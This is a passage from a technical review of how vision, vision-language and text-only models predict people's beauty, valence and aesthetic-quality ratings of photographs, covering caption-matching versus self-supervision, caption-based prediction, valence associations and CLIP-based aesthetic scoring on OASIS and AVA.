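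The combined model scores 0.067 higher than the self-supervised model and about 0.057 higher than the model trained only on captions. The two training tasks evidently complement each other, so the 0.067 gain comes from combining them rather than from language alone.

Some of the improvement may also come from extra training. A model that learns by both methods processes more versions of each picture than a model that learns by one, so it uses more computation even though the pictures are the same. A self-supervised model given the same computation would be a fairer comparison, but the nine models don't include one. *SLIP* also reports the same ranking of the three methods for recognising ImageNet objects with a linear probe. The combined training seems to produce better visual features for many purposes, and predicting beauty may just be one of them.

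The two articles also differ on which model sizes benefit from captions. In the survey, caption matching beats self-supervision for Small and Large but falls slightly behind for Base. In the preprint, it is slightly ahead for Small and Base and slightly behind for Large. The difference in targets could explain this. If captions don't help the Large model with beauty on OASIS, its average gain of 0.046 over four sets of ratings requires an average gain of at least 0.061 on the other three, which is possible. The Base and Large labels could also be swapped in one article, because switching them in either would make the directions agree.

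The survey's result for Base is inconsistent, though the difference is too small to matter whichever direction is right. The article reports a difference above zero in 885 of 1,000 resamplings of the raters, but a mean difference of −0.009. With that mean and interval, roughly 86% of the resamplings should fall below zero, so 885 is probably the number in which self-supervision won.

A more serious problem is that Conwell and colleagues report the same estimate (0.121) and the same interval for two different comparisons. One is the combined model's lead over caption matching at the Large size, and the other is the lead of OpenAI's Large CLIP over the combined model. The estimate and both ends of the interval are very unlikely to match to three decimal places by chance, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error.

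If both figures were right, the combined Large model would score 0.749, slightly more than the ConvNeXt, after training on about the same number of pictures. If the second figure is wrong, readers can't tell from the text how far ahead OpenAI's model is.

Despite the error, the training collection appears to matter more than whether the model learns from captions at all. OpenAI's CLIP and the caption-matching model trained on YFCC15M learned by the same method, and the combined model's score lies between theirs. If either 0.121 figure is correct, the scores of those two models differ by at least that much, which is more than twice the 0.046 gained at this size by replacing self-supervision with captions. Conwell and colleagues take this as a sign that the pictures matter, but OpenAI's collection has about 27 times as many of both pictures and captions, so the comparison can't show which of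 the two helped.

An effect found with 15 million pictures also may not be the same with 400 million. In *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale*, Weers, Shankar and colleagues (2023) point out that the evidence for combining self-supervision with captions came from collections of fewer than 20 million examples, whereas developers commonly train such models on more than 100 million. They tested a related combination, in which the self-supervised task is to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and concluded that it doesn't help at scale. They studied general vision tasks rather than ratings of beauty, but part of the combined model's advantage may still be limited to small collections, where captions alone don't provide enough training.

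In *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of controlled comparison to predict people's ratings and their brain responses in the ventral visual system, the part of the brain that recognises what is in view. With architecture and pictures fixed, they found strong evidence that captions improve the prediction of ratings but no evidence that they improve the prediction of brain responses. One explanation is that captions supply information people use after visual recognition, when they decide how to answer. That would count against the idea that visual processing alone produces the ratings. However, brain scans are noisy, so a small improvement in predicting brain responses could also have gone unnoticed.

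### Opinions in the captions

Even a gain clearly caused by captions would have two possible explanations. Captions may help a model tell a wedding from a funeral, which helps predict how people feel about the image. Or the captions may express those feelings directly. Conwell and colleagues raise the second possibility with the example of a sunset captioned "a picture of a beautiful sunset". If people tend to write "beautiful" under the pictures that raters would also call beautiful, then CLIP has in effect learned from a large, noisy set of beauty ratings, and the probe would be recovering what it learned from them.

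The experiment with the nine models doesn't remove this problem. YFCC15M contains raw captions and titles from web pages, and the supplement to *SLIP* describes only light preprocessing before training. The caption-trained models, unlike the self-supervised models, could therefore learn from any compliments people wrote about their photographs.

But the same experiment suggests that the leak is small in a collection of that size. Captions presumably mention beauty far more often than arousal, so leaked opinions should help most with predicting beauty. Yet for beauty on OASIS, caption matching beats self-supervision by only 0.0098, and the upper end of the interval is 0.041. OpenAI's unreleased collection is much larger, so the leak could be bigger there.

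A direct test would train two models on the same pictures, one with the original captions and one with the evaluative words removed. Conwell and colleagues call for a control of this kind, and for self-supervised models trained on much larger collections. They say that until someone runs these experiments, CLIP's better scores are not firm evidence that people's feelings draw on linguistic abstractions. Removing evaluative words would still leave some opinions in the captions. For example, "golden light over the bay at last" contains no word for beauty, but few people would write it under a dull picture.

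The objection is strong against the claim that language helps by supplying abstract concepts, because simple labelling could produce the same gain. It is weaker against the claim that learning from images and text together captures evaluative reactions, since opinions attached to pictures are one way that could happen.

### How training data shape associations with valence

A study of bias provides evidence that the choice of training data affects evaluations. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether each model's embeddings place one group of things, such as flowers, closer to pleasant things than they place another, such as insects. They did not predict ratings.

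Their measure is the embedding association test. For an item w, a set A of pleasant items and a set B of unpleasant ones, it first computes

s(w) = mean similarity of w to A − mean similarity of w to B

and then compares the two groups X and Y:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In an invented example, two flower pictures have s values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two insect pictures have values of 0.02 and −0.02. The group means are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation is about 0.052, and d is about 1.55. A positive d means the model's associations are in the same direction as most people's.

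Ghate and colleagues represented pleasantness and unpleasantness with OASIS photographs and with words that people had rated for pleasantness. They ran 26 tests on each model, using pictures, words or both. The associations were in the same direction as people's in 79% of the 3,406 results. They were strongest for flowers over insects and musical instruments over weapons, with an average effect size (d) above 1 whether the items were pictures or words.

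The researchers also found that a model's training dataset predicts the strength of its associations. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a collection whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word, d is 0.351 higher for models trained on OpenAI's data and 0.608 higher for models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality. Architecture and number of parameters made no significant difference.

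The nine models in the experiment learned from YFCC15M, which differs only marginally from CC12M in this analysis, while OpenAI's collection gives clearly stronger associations with valence. Ghate and colleagues did not test whether stronger associations go along with better predictions of ratings. If they do, captions should have a weak effect in models trained on YFCC15M, and the small gains in the table could understate what captions contributed to OpenAI's CLIP.

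The study can't show whether the captions or the images are responsible, because changing the dataset changes both. Earlier research found similar associations in models trained only on images, so captions can't be the only source of these associations.

Dataset size had no significant effect either, but this result is harder to interpret. Ghate and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models had linked larger datasets to less bias. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) also links dataset scale to bias, specifically the tendency to judge traits such as trustworthiness from a face. The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because Ghate and colleagues put dataset and dataset size into the same regression. After the regression accounts for the family of datasets a model was trained on, size can explain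 only differences within that family. The null result therefore doesn't show that a model would learn the same associations from 400 million pairs as from 15 million.

The same model sometimes forms opposite associations with a group depending on whether it receives pictures or names. In tests that use only pictures, models associate pleasant items more with older people than with younger people, but the order is reversed in tests that use only words. The reversal may partly be an artefact, because the word tests often use old-fashioned names that are rare in the training data and that the models may represent poorly.

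The models that most strongly associate flowers and musical instruments with pleasantness also tend to be the best at ordinary image tasks. Across the different combinations of pictures and words, the correlation between the strength of the association and performance on 35 such tasks is 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers over insects and 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments over weapons. This makes it difficult to tell whether the associations come from opinions in the captions or from general ability. A model that recognises weapons more reliably will also separate them more cleanly from pleasant things, even if no caption in its training data called a weapon unpleasant.

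## Predicting from descriptions alone with language models

All the networks discussed so far took the photograph itself as input, including those trained with captions. A more direct way to find out what the picture contributes is to remove it and predict ratings from a description alone. A captioning program describes the photograph, a language model trained only on text turns the description into an embedding, and a linear probe predicts the rating from the embedding. If the description works as well as the photograph, words can convey most of what the raters respond to.

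### A photograph reduced to one caption

Conwell and colleagues ran this experiment in their 2024 preprint, using beauty ratings of the 900 OASIS photographs. CLIP's image encoder (ViT-B/32, a smaller relative of the model that did best in the survey) turns a photograph into an embedding. A captioning program called CLIPCap then converts the embedding into a "prefix" of ten vectors like those that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses to represent words. GPT-2 writes the caption by continuing from the prefix as it would from the opening words of a sentence.

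The researchers then delete the prefix and run the most probable caption through GPT-2 again, so that the model processes only words. They fit linear probes to every layer at each stage, as before.

| What the probe receives | Explainable variance explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image encoder | 84.8% | 83.2% to 85.6% |
| GPT-2 with the prefix | at most 85.3% | |
| GPT-2 with the caption alone | 38.6% | 37.2% to 40.1% |
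| Counts of the words in the caption | 19.4% | 18.6% to 20.1% |

The first two rows are practically equal, so the prefix keeps the information that the probe uses. GPT-2's own layers add almost nothing to it. GPT-2's training text presumably included descriptions of beautiful things, but knowledge from that text helps a fitted probe little because the human ratings already set the probe's weights.

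Most of the accuracy is lost without the prefix. The caption's 38.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61 with the mean ratings, slightly below the 0.643 of an average individual rater. The image encoder's 84.8% corresponds to about 0.91, which roughly matches the average of seven raters. Conwell and colleagues also gave GPT-2 the prefix and caption together, which worked better than the caption alone. The caption could hardly have added any information about the photograph, since GPT-2 generated it from the prefix.

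A probe trained on word counts learns a weight for each word, perhaps a positive one for "beach", and adds up the weights of the words in a caption. A probe trained on GPT-2's embeddings of the same captions explains twice as much variance, and Conwell and colleagues conclude that single words cannot account for the captions' predictive power.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Word counts treat "beach" and "shore" as unrelated, and in only 900 captions many words must occur just once or twice, too rarely for the probe to learn useful weights for them. An embedding can place related words close together, so what the probe learns about "beach" also applies to "shore". This alone could explain GPT-2's advantage, without any contribution from how the words combine into a sentence. A fairer baseline would average the embeddings of the separate words, ignoring their order.

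### Better captioners and text encoders

GPT-2 was already old when the preprint came out, and Conwell and colleagues point out that even the best captioners of the time made mistakes no person would make. They therefore tried two more captioners and two more text encoders, which are language models that turn captions into embeddings. The captioners were CLIP-Caption-Reward, which was trained with a reward for captions that have a high CLIP similarity to the image, and GIT (Generative Image-to-Text Transformer), which doesn't use CLIP. The text encoders were GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and Sentence-BERT (SBERT), which was trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings.

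The table shows the share of explainable variance in OASIS beauty ratings that each predictor explains, with 95% intervals in brackets. CLIP's image encoder scores 0.827 (0.818 to 0.835) in the same comparison.

| Text encoder | CLIPCap captions | CLIP-Caption-Reward captions | GIT captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.386 (0.372 to 0.401) | 0.464 (0.447 to 0.481) | 0.424 (0.407 to 0.440) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.385 (0.368 to 0.401) | 0.452 (0.435 to 0.469) | 0.478 (0.457 to 0.496) |
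| SBERT | 0.516 (0.505 to 0.527) | 0.548 (0.536 to 0.560) | 0.599 (0.586 to 0.610) |

The preprint's text differs slightly from these numbers. It gives 58% as the upper limit for every combination, but SBERT over GIT captions reaches 59.9%, and the lower end of its interval is also above 58%. The image encoder's score is 84.8% in the main experiment but 82.7% here. The text and table probably come from different runs, and the differences are too small to affect the argument. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they account for variation in the sample of raters but not in the sample of photographs.

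Within each column, the captions are identical and only the encoder changes. Replacing GPT-2 with SBERT raises the score by between 0.08 and 0.18, so at least that part of GPT-2's shortfall can't be due to information missing from the captions. Using a larger model helps much less, as GPT-2 XL scores no higher than GPT-2 on the two sets of captions that involve CLIP and about 0.05 higher on the GIT captions. The captioner also affects the score. With the same encoder, the best set of captions scores 0.08 or 0.09 higher than the worst.

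The best combination scores 0.599, about level with the 0.607 average of the 18 self-supervised vision networks in the same preprint. A short machine-written description, embedded by a model trained only on text, therefore predicts average beauty ratings about as well as a typical self-supervised network that analyses the photograph, but much less well than CLIP. The result still depends on images, because the captioner had to learn from them.

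Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the beauty experiment with captioners and language models from 2025 or 2026. These newer models are far better at both steps, so the 59.9% result, which came from one group of small, dated models, is not an upper limit on what can be predicted from text.

The closest study to a repeat is *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (2025). It had GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, rate valence and arousal from 0 to 100 using only a description that a GPT model had written from the image. These ratings don't belong in the table above because GPT-4 Turbo writes them out and because they don't concern beauty. The design is useful because the study also has ratings that the model gave with the image present.

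A newer model's written ratings can be very accurate when it sees the image. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated the OASIS photographs in twenty separate runs, and its ratings correlate with the human averages at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. Some of that accuracy could come from memory, since the OASIS ratings have been public for years. The correlations also don't show how much GPT-4o needs the pictures. Testing that would require it to rate descriptions of the same 900 photographs.

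### Omission by the caption or failure of the encoder

Captions can predict ratings poorly for two reasons. The caption may omit whatever made people like the photograph, or it may contain enough information but the language model fails to represent how people would evaluate what the caption describes. For example, "a plate of mouldy bread" is enough to predict a low rating. If the text encoder places this caption near other captions about bread and far from captions about other disgusting things, a probe will predict too high a rating.

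The distinction can be made exact. Let y be a photograph's mean rating and c its caption. The variance of the ratings then splits into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | c]) + E[Var(y | c)]

The variance in photographs' ratings can be split into the variance in average rating between captions and the variance among photographs that share a caption. An ideal predictor given only the captions could predict all of the first part but none of the second.

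Suppose two photographs both get the caption "a sunset over the sea" and have mean ratings of 6.2 and 5.0, while two others both get "a plate of food" and have mean ratings of 5.0 and 2.2. The averages for the two captions are 5.6 and 3.6. The total variance is 2.16, of which 1.00 lies between the captions and 1.16 within them, so predictions from the captions alone could explain at most 46% of it. If predictions from a language model's embeddings explained 30%, then 54 of the 70 missing percentage points would be due to the captions and the other 16 to the language model.

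Real captions are nearly all unique, so one cannot simply average the ratings for each caption. The 38.6% and 59.9% figures are lower bounds on what the captions contain, and the experiment gives no upper bound.

An experiment could separate the two causes by adding human readers, who are a good benchmark because they know how people evaluate things. One group would rate the photographs for beauty, as the OASIS raters did. A second group would read only the descriptions and rate how beautiful they expect each photograph to be. A language model would process the same descriptions. Suppose that a probe on the image explains 85% of the variance in the first group's ratings, the readers' average ratings explain 70%, and the language model explains 60%. The 15 points between the image probe and the readers would be a fair estimate of what the descriptions omit, and the 10 points between the readers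 and the language model would be a fair estimate of what the model fails to use. If the readers also reached only 60%, the descriptions' omissions would account for the whole gap between the image probe and the language model.

The descriptions should range in length from one sentence to a page. If readers predict ratings better from the longer versions, the short ones left out something relevant. Conwell and colleagues suggest a related step, collecting captions from many people and merging them into one representation per picture. The set should also include pairs of photographs with the same subject but very different ratings. Otherwise readers could do well just by knowing which subjects people prefer, such as lakes over car parks.

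The descriptions could contain opinions, as with CLIP's training captions, so each should also have a version without evaluative words. A probe also has an advantage over the readers because it is fitted to ratings of photographs, whereas they would answer without such practice. Asking a generative model for written ratings of the same descriptions would make that part of the comparison fairer.

### Valence and arousal of words

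For single words, there is already good evidence that text-only models represent how people evaluate things. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings come from two published collections. The Glasgow Norms cover valence, arousal, dominance (how much control a word makes people feel), size, gender, concreteness and imageability (how easy something is to picture). The Lancaster Norms cover how strongly people experience a concept through six senses, including internal bodily sensation, and through actions of five body parts.

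The models followed the instructions given to the human raters and answered in writing. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

GPT-3.5's valence ratings have a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human averages, and 0.83 with a second collection of human ratings that Xu and colleagues used as a check. For both valence and arousal, each of the two text-only models' ratings match individual people's ratings more closely than people's ratings match each other. The averaging effect described earlier probably explains part of this advantage, since a model's answers may stay close to common opinion. The models could also have memorized some ratings, because both collections are public.

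The text-only models do much worse on sensory and motor ratings. Across all four models, Xu and colleagues found no evidence in 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow ratings that a model agrees with people less than people agree with each other. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions. Text alone therefore seems to convey that a flower is pleasant much better than it conveys how a flower smells or feels.

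To estimate what visual training adds, they measured how strongly each of the 18 kinds of rating is associated with vision in the human data. The models with visual training had improved most on the kinds with the strongest association. The strength of the association explains about 70% of the variation across ratings in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. Valence and arousal are only weakly associated with vision, so this analysis would predict only a modest gain for them from learning with images.

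GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its visual training, and Xu and colleagues say that they can't isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 also improved on taste, even though people's taste ratings barely correlate with their visual ratings (0.01). GPT-3.5's taste ratings agreed with individuals 2.79 standard deviations less than people agreed with each other, while for GPT-4 the gap was 0.05. That improvement probably came from something other than images, which may also have helped GPT-4 with visual ratings.

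Inaccurate ratings from a text-only model don't prove that it lacks the relevant information. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words. It considers the same method for sensory and motor ratings, as a cheaper alternative to training on images. Like a linear probe, fine-tuning uses human answers to bring out what a model has learned from other data.

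These results do not necessarily apply to photographs. Beauty is not among the 18 kinds of rating, and a word covers everything that people call by that name, so a model can represent "flower" as pleasant without being able to rank two photographs of flowers. Xu and colleagues list the visual beauty of a flower among the experiences that may be hard to learn from language alone, though they did not test it. Their results do suggest that a current language model would rarely fail because of errors in estimating how people feel about bread, mould or sunsets. If captions predicted beauty poorly with such a model, missing detail in the captions would be the more likely cause.

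### Emotional videos described in words

In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can handle particular scenes as well as single words. They used 2,180 emotionally evocative videos that people had already rated on 34 categories of emotion. The language model Llama-3.1 received descriptions written by people, and Qwen2-VL, a generative vision-language model, received the videos themselves. Each model made millions of choices, each time picking the odd one out of three videos. An algorithm then converted each model's choices into 30 numbers per video, with similar numbers for videos the model tended to group together. These numbers summarise the models' answers and are not embeddings from inside the models.

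To measure how well the numbers separate the emotions, the researchers matched each video to the emotion categories with the closest typical values. Llama-3.1, which had only descriptions, did no worse than Qwen2-VL. The right category was among the top three for 72.43% of the videos with Llama-3.1 and 70.14% with Qwen2-VL.

Llama-3.1, which had only written descriptions of the videos, did worse on finer distinctions than Qwen2-VL, which had the videos themselves. Qwen2-VL separated romance from sexual desire and picked out anxiety in videos of extreme sports, and Llama-3.1 did neither. Qwen2-VL's numbers also matched the brain activity of five viewers more closely. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from images is necessary for representing emotion as the brain does. But the descriptions may have left out what distinguishes a romantic scene from a sexual one, and the two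 models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. Testing Qwen2-VL on the written descriptions alone would have held the model fixed and shown how much of the gap is due to the missing video.

### Captions and judgements of similarity

Descriptions can do better than image features at a different task when the captioners and text encoders are recent. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) collected six captions for each photograph in a widely used set of everyday scenes, one written by a person and five by open vision-language models. They embedded every caption with five language models trained only on text. This varies the caption and the encoder separately, as in the table for beauty, but with much newer systems.

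One of their tests uses 100 of the photographs, which eight people had arranged so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers checked whether the photographs whose caption embeddings were furthest apart were also the ones that people had placed furthest apart. Captions by two of the models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, when embedded with Qwen3 Embedding or KaLM Embedding, matched the human arrangements better than every set of image features in the comparison, including those from networks trained by the CLIP method.

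The encoders ranked in the same order as they did for beauty. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, which their developers tuned to represent the meaning of whole texts, beat models that only learned to predict the next word, including the much newer Llama-3.1. This makes it more likely that GPT-2 was a poor choice for the original experiment because it had only learned to predict the next word, and that a larger model of the same type would not have solved the problem.

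A single short caption also seems to omit a good deal. The human captions have about 11 words, compared with 28 to 37 for the three most detailed machine-written sets, and they matched people's similarity judgements less well than the machine-written ones. In a separate test on brain activity, the averaged embeddings of five human captions did as well as a single machine-written caption. Conwell and colleagues used only one caption per photograph.

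Captions can predict similarity judgments better than images without containing more information, because the similarity test compares distances with no fitted weights. An image embedding may encode lighting, viewpoint and texture, which affect its distances even if people ignore them when they sort photographs by similarity. A caption helps by leaving most of this out. When Bavaresco and colleagues predicted brain activity with fitted regressions, whose weights could adapt to the task, image features did slightly better. The beauty experiments also use fitted weights, and lighting and viewpoint are presumably part of what the raters like.

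Similarity is also a property of a pair of pictures, while people rate the beauty of each picture separately. Two photographs of the same beach, one in golden light and one under a flat grey sky with a row of bins in front, are similar but may differ greatly in beauty. A mountain lake and a human face may be equally beautiful and have nothing else in common. A caption that gets the subject right contains most of the information needed to judge similarity well, but to predict beauty it must also describe details such as the light and the bins.

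### Pictures that people prefer

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, come closer to evaluation because their data include people's choices between pictures. They compare vision and language models that were trained separately, mainly DINOv2, a self-supervised vision network, with language models including BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. To measure alignment, they fit a ridge regression that predicts one model's embeddings of captions from the other's embeddings of the pictures, or the reverse. The alignment score is the average correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out examples.

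The images come from Pick-a-Pic, a collection for which people typed a prompt, received two computer-generated images and chose the one they preferred. In a sample of 1,000 such choices, the preferred images aligned more strongly with their prompts than the rejected ones did, in both directions and for all pairs of models. The models had no shared training, and the result might suggest that language models contain information about which pictures people like.

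He and colleagues interpret it more cautiously, as agreement about which image fits the prompt better. Someone who asks for a derelict factory at night will probably reject a picture of a cottage, however beautiful it is. The alignment measure also applies to a whole group of pictures, so it shows a consistent difference between preferred and rejected images, but not how often alignment would identify the preferred image in a pair.

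Another of their experiments suggests that alignment mostly reflects how well a caption fits an image, which can be completely unrelated to the image's beauty. Removing the background or the main objects from photographs substantially lowered the alignment with their captions. Turning the photographs grey did not noticeably lower it for the main models, and lowered it only slightly for three further families of language models. A grey photograph of a sunset still fits the caption "a sunset over the sea", but few people would rate it as highly for beauty as the colour original.

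## CLIP and the aesthetic quality of photographs

Converting a photograph to greyscale keeps its subject but removes its colour. Colour is one of the qualities that photographers argue about, along with light, sharpness and composition. Computer scientists call the study of these qualities image aesthetic assessment. They have their own photographs and scores, separate from the psychologists' OASIS, and since 2022 several of their models have been built on CLIP.

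### Contest votes as a measure of quality

The usual test set is *AVA* (Aesthetic Visual Analysis; Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012). It has about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where hobbyists and professionals enter pictures in themed contests and members rate them from 1 to 10. Each photograph has about 210 votes on average, slightly more than the number of beauty ratings per picture in OASIS. The models have to predict the mean vote.

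A contest vote, unlike a beauty rating, depends on the theme. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, point out that prizes go to the best entries within a contest, so votes are comparable within a theme but not between themes. A fine photograph of a bicycle should do badly in a contest about skies. A model that receives only the picture has no information about the theme, so it can't predict some of the variation in AVA, however good its features are. Murray and colleagues found that contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tend to get lower votes. A model could therefore gain accuracy on AVA by detecting frightening subjects, which has little to do with how well someone took the picture.

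### The 2022 test of CLIP on AVA

In *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022) ran an early test of CLIP on these votes. At the time, most models for the task started from a network trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet. They thought this was a poor starting point because a network that must recognise a dog in any light learns to ignore lighting. CLIP learns from captions, which mention light, style and layout, and sometimes say that a picture is beautiful. The study used CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, training on 229,971 photographs and testing on 25,551.

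They first tried scoring photographs with words alone. They collected 27 adjectives of praise and 12 of criticism from WordNet, a database of synonyms, and put each into a phrase such as "a beautiful picture". They then tested every pairing of a positive and a negative adjective on the training photographs, scoring each photograph by its similarity to the positive phrase minus its similarity to the negative one. "Outstanding" and "horrible" predicted the mean votes best.

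This is not quite zero-shot prediction, because the choice of words depended on human votes. With 324 candidate pairs and 230,000 photographs, the winning pair is very unlikely to be a fluke. It contained "outstanding", a word that suits a contest entry, rather than "beautiful", which was also on the list.

A second version combined each adjective with the names of 1,000 ImageNet categories, producing phrases such as "an outstanding picture of a dog" and "a horrible picture of a dog". A third version averaged the 1,000 positive phrases into one vector and the 1,000 negative ones into another. Hentschel and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to CLIP's features, and finally fine-tuned the encoder, adjusting all its weights to predict the votes. They probed and fine-tuned a second vision transformer in the same way. It had nearly the same design but was trained on the 14 million labelled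 pictures of the larger ImageNet.

| Method | Correctly placed above or below 5 | Rank correlation with mean vote | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "above 5" | 70.3% | | |
| CLIP, two phrases | 72.5% | 0.435 | 0.453 |
| CLIP, phrases with subjects | 73.7% | 0.539 | 0.554 |
| CLIP, averaged phrases | 75.6% | 0.539 | 0.554 |
| Linear probe, ImageNet network | 76.7% | 0.574 | 0.587 |
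| Linear probe, CLIP | 80.0% | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuned ImageNet network | 79.3% | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.6% | 0.731 | 0.741 |

The correlations are more useful than the percentages, since seven in ten photographs have a mean score above 5. The two bare phrases predict about 21% of the variance in scores, the phrases with subjects 31% and the CLIP probe 48%. The phrases with subjects therefore predict nearly two-thirds as much variance as the probe, which is a lot for a method that uses votes only to choose two adjectives. The second and third versions have identical correlations because adding up a picture's similarities to 1,000 phrases gives practically the same ranking as taking its similarity to their average.

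The CLIP probe, which fits one weight for each of 768 features, also beats the fully fine-tuned ImageNet network. With fine-tuning, CLIP reached its best result after 35 passes through the data, and the ImageNet network after 247. In 2022, fine-tuned CLIP had the highest correlations of any model that Hentschel and colleagues compared on the same split of AVA. Newer models have since outperformed plain CLIP probes on other sets of photographs.

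A probe on the same encoder predicts beauty ratings on OASIS with a correlation of about 0.91, far above the 0.694 for AVA. Part of the gap may come from the probes, since the OASIS figure is for the best layer, but differences between the pictures probably explain more of it. OASIS ranges from beaches to rubbish, so a model can predict much of the variation in ratings by recognising the subject. AVA contains pictures that someone thought good enough to enter in a contest, so more of the variation depends on how they treat their subjects and on the contest themes, which the model isn't given.

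### Captions or better-suited pictures

Hentschel and colleagues tested whether CLIP's much larger training collection explained the result by comparing four networks with the same older architecture, ResNet-50. The one trained on ImageNet's labels reached a correlation of 0.567. Two CLIP-type models trained on public collections of about the same size did better, reaching 0.631 with the 12 million image-text pairs of CC12M and 0.673 with the 15 million of YFCC15M. OpenAI's version, trained on 400 million pairs, reached 0.682.

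The size of the collection therefore can't explain CLIP's lead over the ImageNet network on AVA. The last two figures are surprisingly close, given that OpenAI's CLIP was far ahead of models trained on YFCC15M in the survey by Conwell and colleagues. A plausible reason is that YFCC15M comes from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose pictures resemble AVA's more than most images on the web do.

The choice of training pictures also weakens the case for captions. The ImageNet network was trained with labels instead of captions, but also on different pictures from the YFCC15M model, and pictures by keen photographers may be better training for judging pictures by keen photographers. The test also doesn't include a self-supervised network trained on the same pictures as the YFCC15M model. Conwell and colleagues made that comparison for beauty on OASIS and found that captions barely helped.

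There is also evidence that a network can learn about photographic quality without captions. Hentschel and colleagues describe earlier work by Pfister, Kobs and Hotho, who degraded attractive stock photographs with image filters and trained a network to distinguish the degraded versions from the originals and to rank the damage. That network then learned to predict AVA's votes faster and better than one trained on object labels. Object recognition may be unusually bad preparation for AVA, in which case the lead that Hentschel and colleagues found for CLIP over object-label training is weaker evidence about the role of language than their paper's title suggests.

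### Why two opposed phrases work better than one

Hentschel and colleagues subtracted an image's similarity to one phrase from its similarity to another. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022) arrived at nearly the same method, CLIP-IQA (for image quality assessment), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*. They explained that a single phrase fails because it can be ambiguous. A picture can be close to "a rich image" because it is full of detail or because it is about wealth. Adding an opposite phrase makes clear which meaning is intended.

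The score comes from the two similarities, s₁ to the positive phrase and s₂ to the negative one, through the softmax function, the same formula that turns similarities into probabilities in CLIP's training:

score = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)/τ)]

In an invented example, a sharp photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.21 to "Good photo." and 0.19 to "Bad photo.", while a blurred photograph of a camera has similarities of 0.24 and 0.25. The blurred photograph scores higher on "Good photo." alone, perhaps because cameras are closely associated with photos. Subtracting the "Bad photo." similarity gives 0.02 for the sharp photograph and −0.01 for the blurred one, so the sharp one ranks higher. The subtraction largely removes the effect of anything the two phrases share, such as the word "photo", because it affects both similarities about equally.

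Wang and colleagues omit the temperature τ from their formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The two pictures then score 0.505 and 0.498, and every picture scores close to 0.5. With τ at 0.01, about the value CLIP learned in training, the two pictures score 0.88 and 0.27. The order is the same either way because the score depends only on the difference s₁ − s₂. This is essentially the zero-shot score described at the start, mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

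### Results for technical quality

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP with the prompts "Good photo." and "Bad photo." on three sets of photographs that people had rated for quality, meaning mostly blur, noise and exposure. The rank correlations between CLIP's scores and people's ratings were 0.695 on KonIQ-10k, 0.612 on LIVE-itW and 0.738 on SPAQ, a set of smartphone pictures. BRISQUE, an older method that relies on hand-designed image statistics, reached 0.705, 0.561 and 0.484 on the same sets. MUSIQ, a network trained on the KonIQ-10k ratings, scored well above both, at 0.924, 0.793 and 0.873.

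The phrases limited CLIP's score more than its image features did. Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and used the KonIQ-10k ratings to tune only the numbers that represent the two phrases. The correlations rose to 0.895, 0.805 and 0.864, close to MUSIQ's. The image embedding already contained the relevant information, which the words "good" and "bad" captured only roughly.

Small changes in wording could also sharply lower the correlation with human ratings. With the template "A photo of", which helps CLIP to recognise objects, the correlation on KonIQ-10k fell from 0.695 to 0.116, presumably because people don't write phrases like "a photo of good". "High quality" and "low quality" gave 0.537. Wang and colleagues compared wordings on KonIQ-10k and LIVE-itW, so their scores on those datasets partly reflect the use of the ratings to choose the phrases. The SPAQ result is therefore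 a better test of the chosen phrases.

Technical quality is different from beauty. A blurred picture of a dancer may be a better photograph than a sharp, well-exposed picture of a car park.

### Results for abstract impressions

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP on what they call the "feel" of a picture, using photographs from AVA and five pairs of opposites: happy and sad, scary and peaceful, complex and simple, natural and synthetic, new and old. For each pair of opposites, they made 15 pairs of photographs and asked 25 people to choose, for example, the one that made them feel happier. CLIP's choices matched people's about 80% of the time on all five, where guessing would give 50%.

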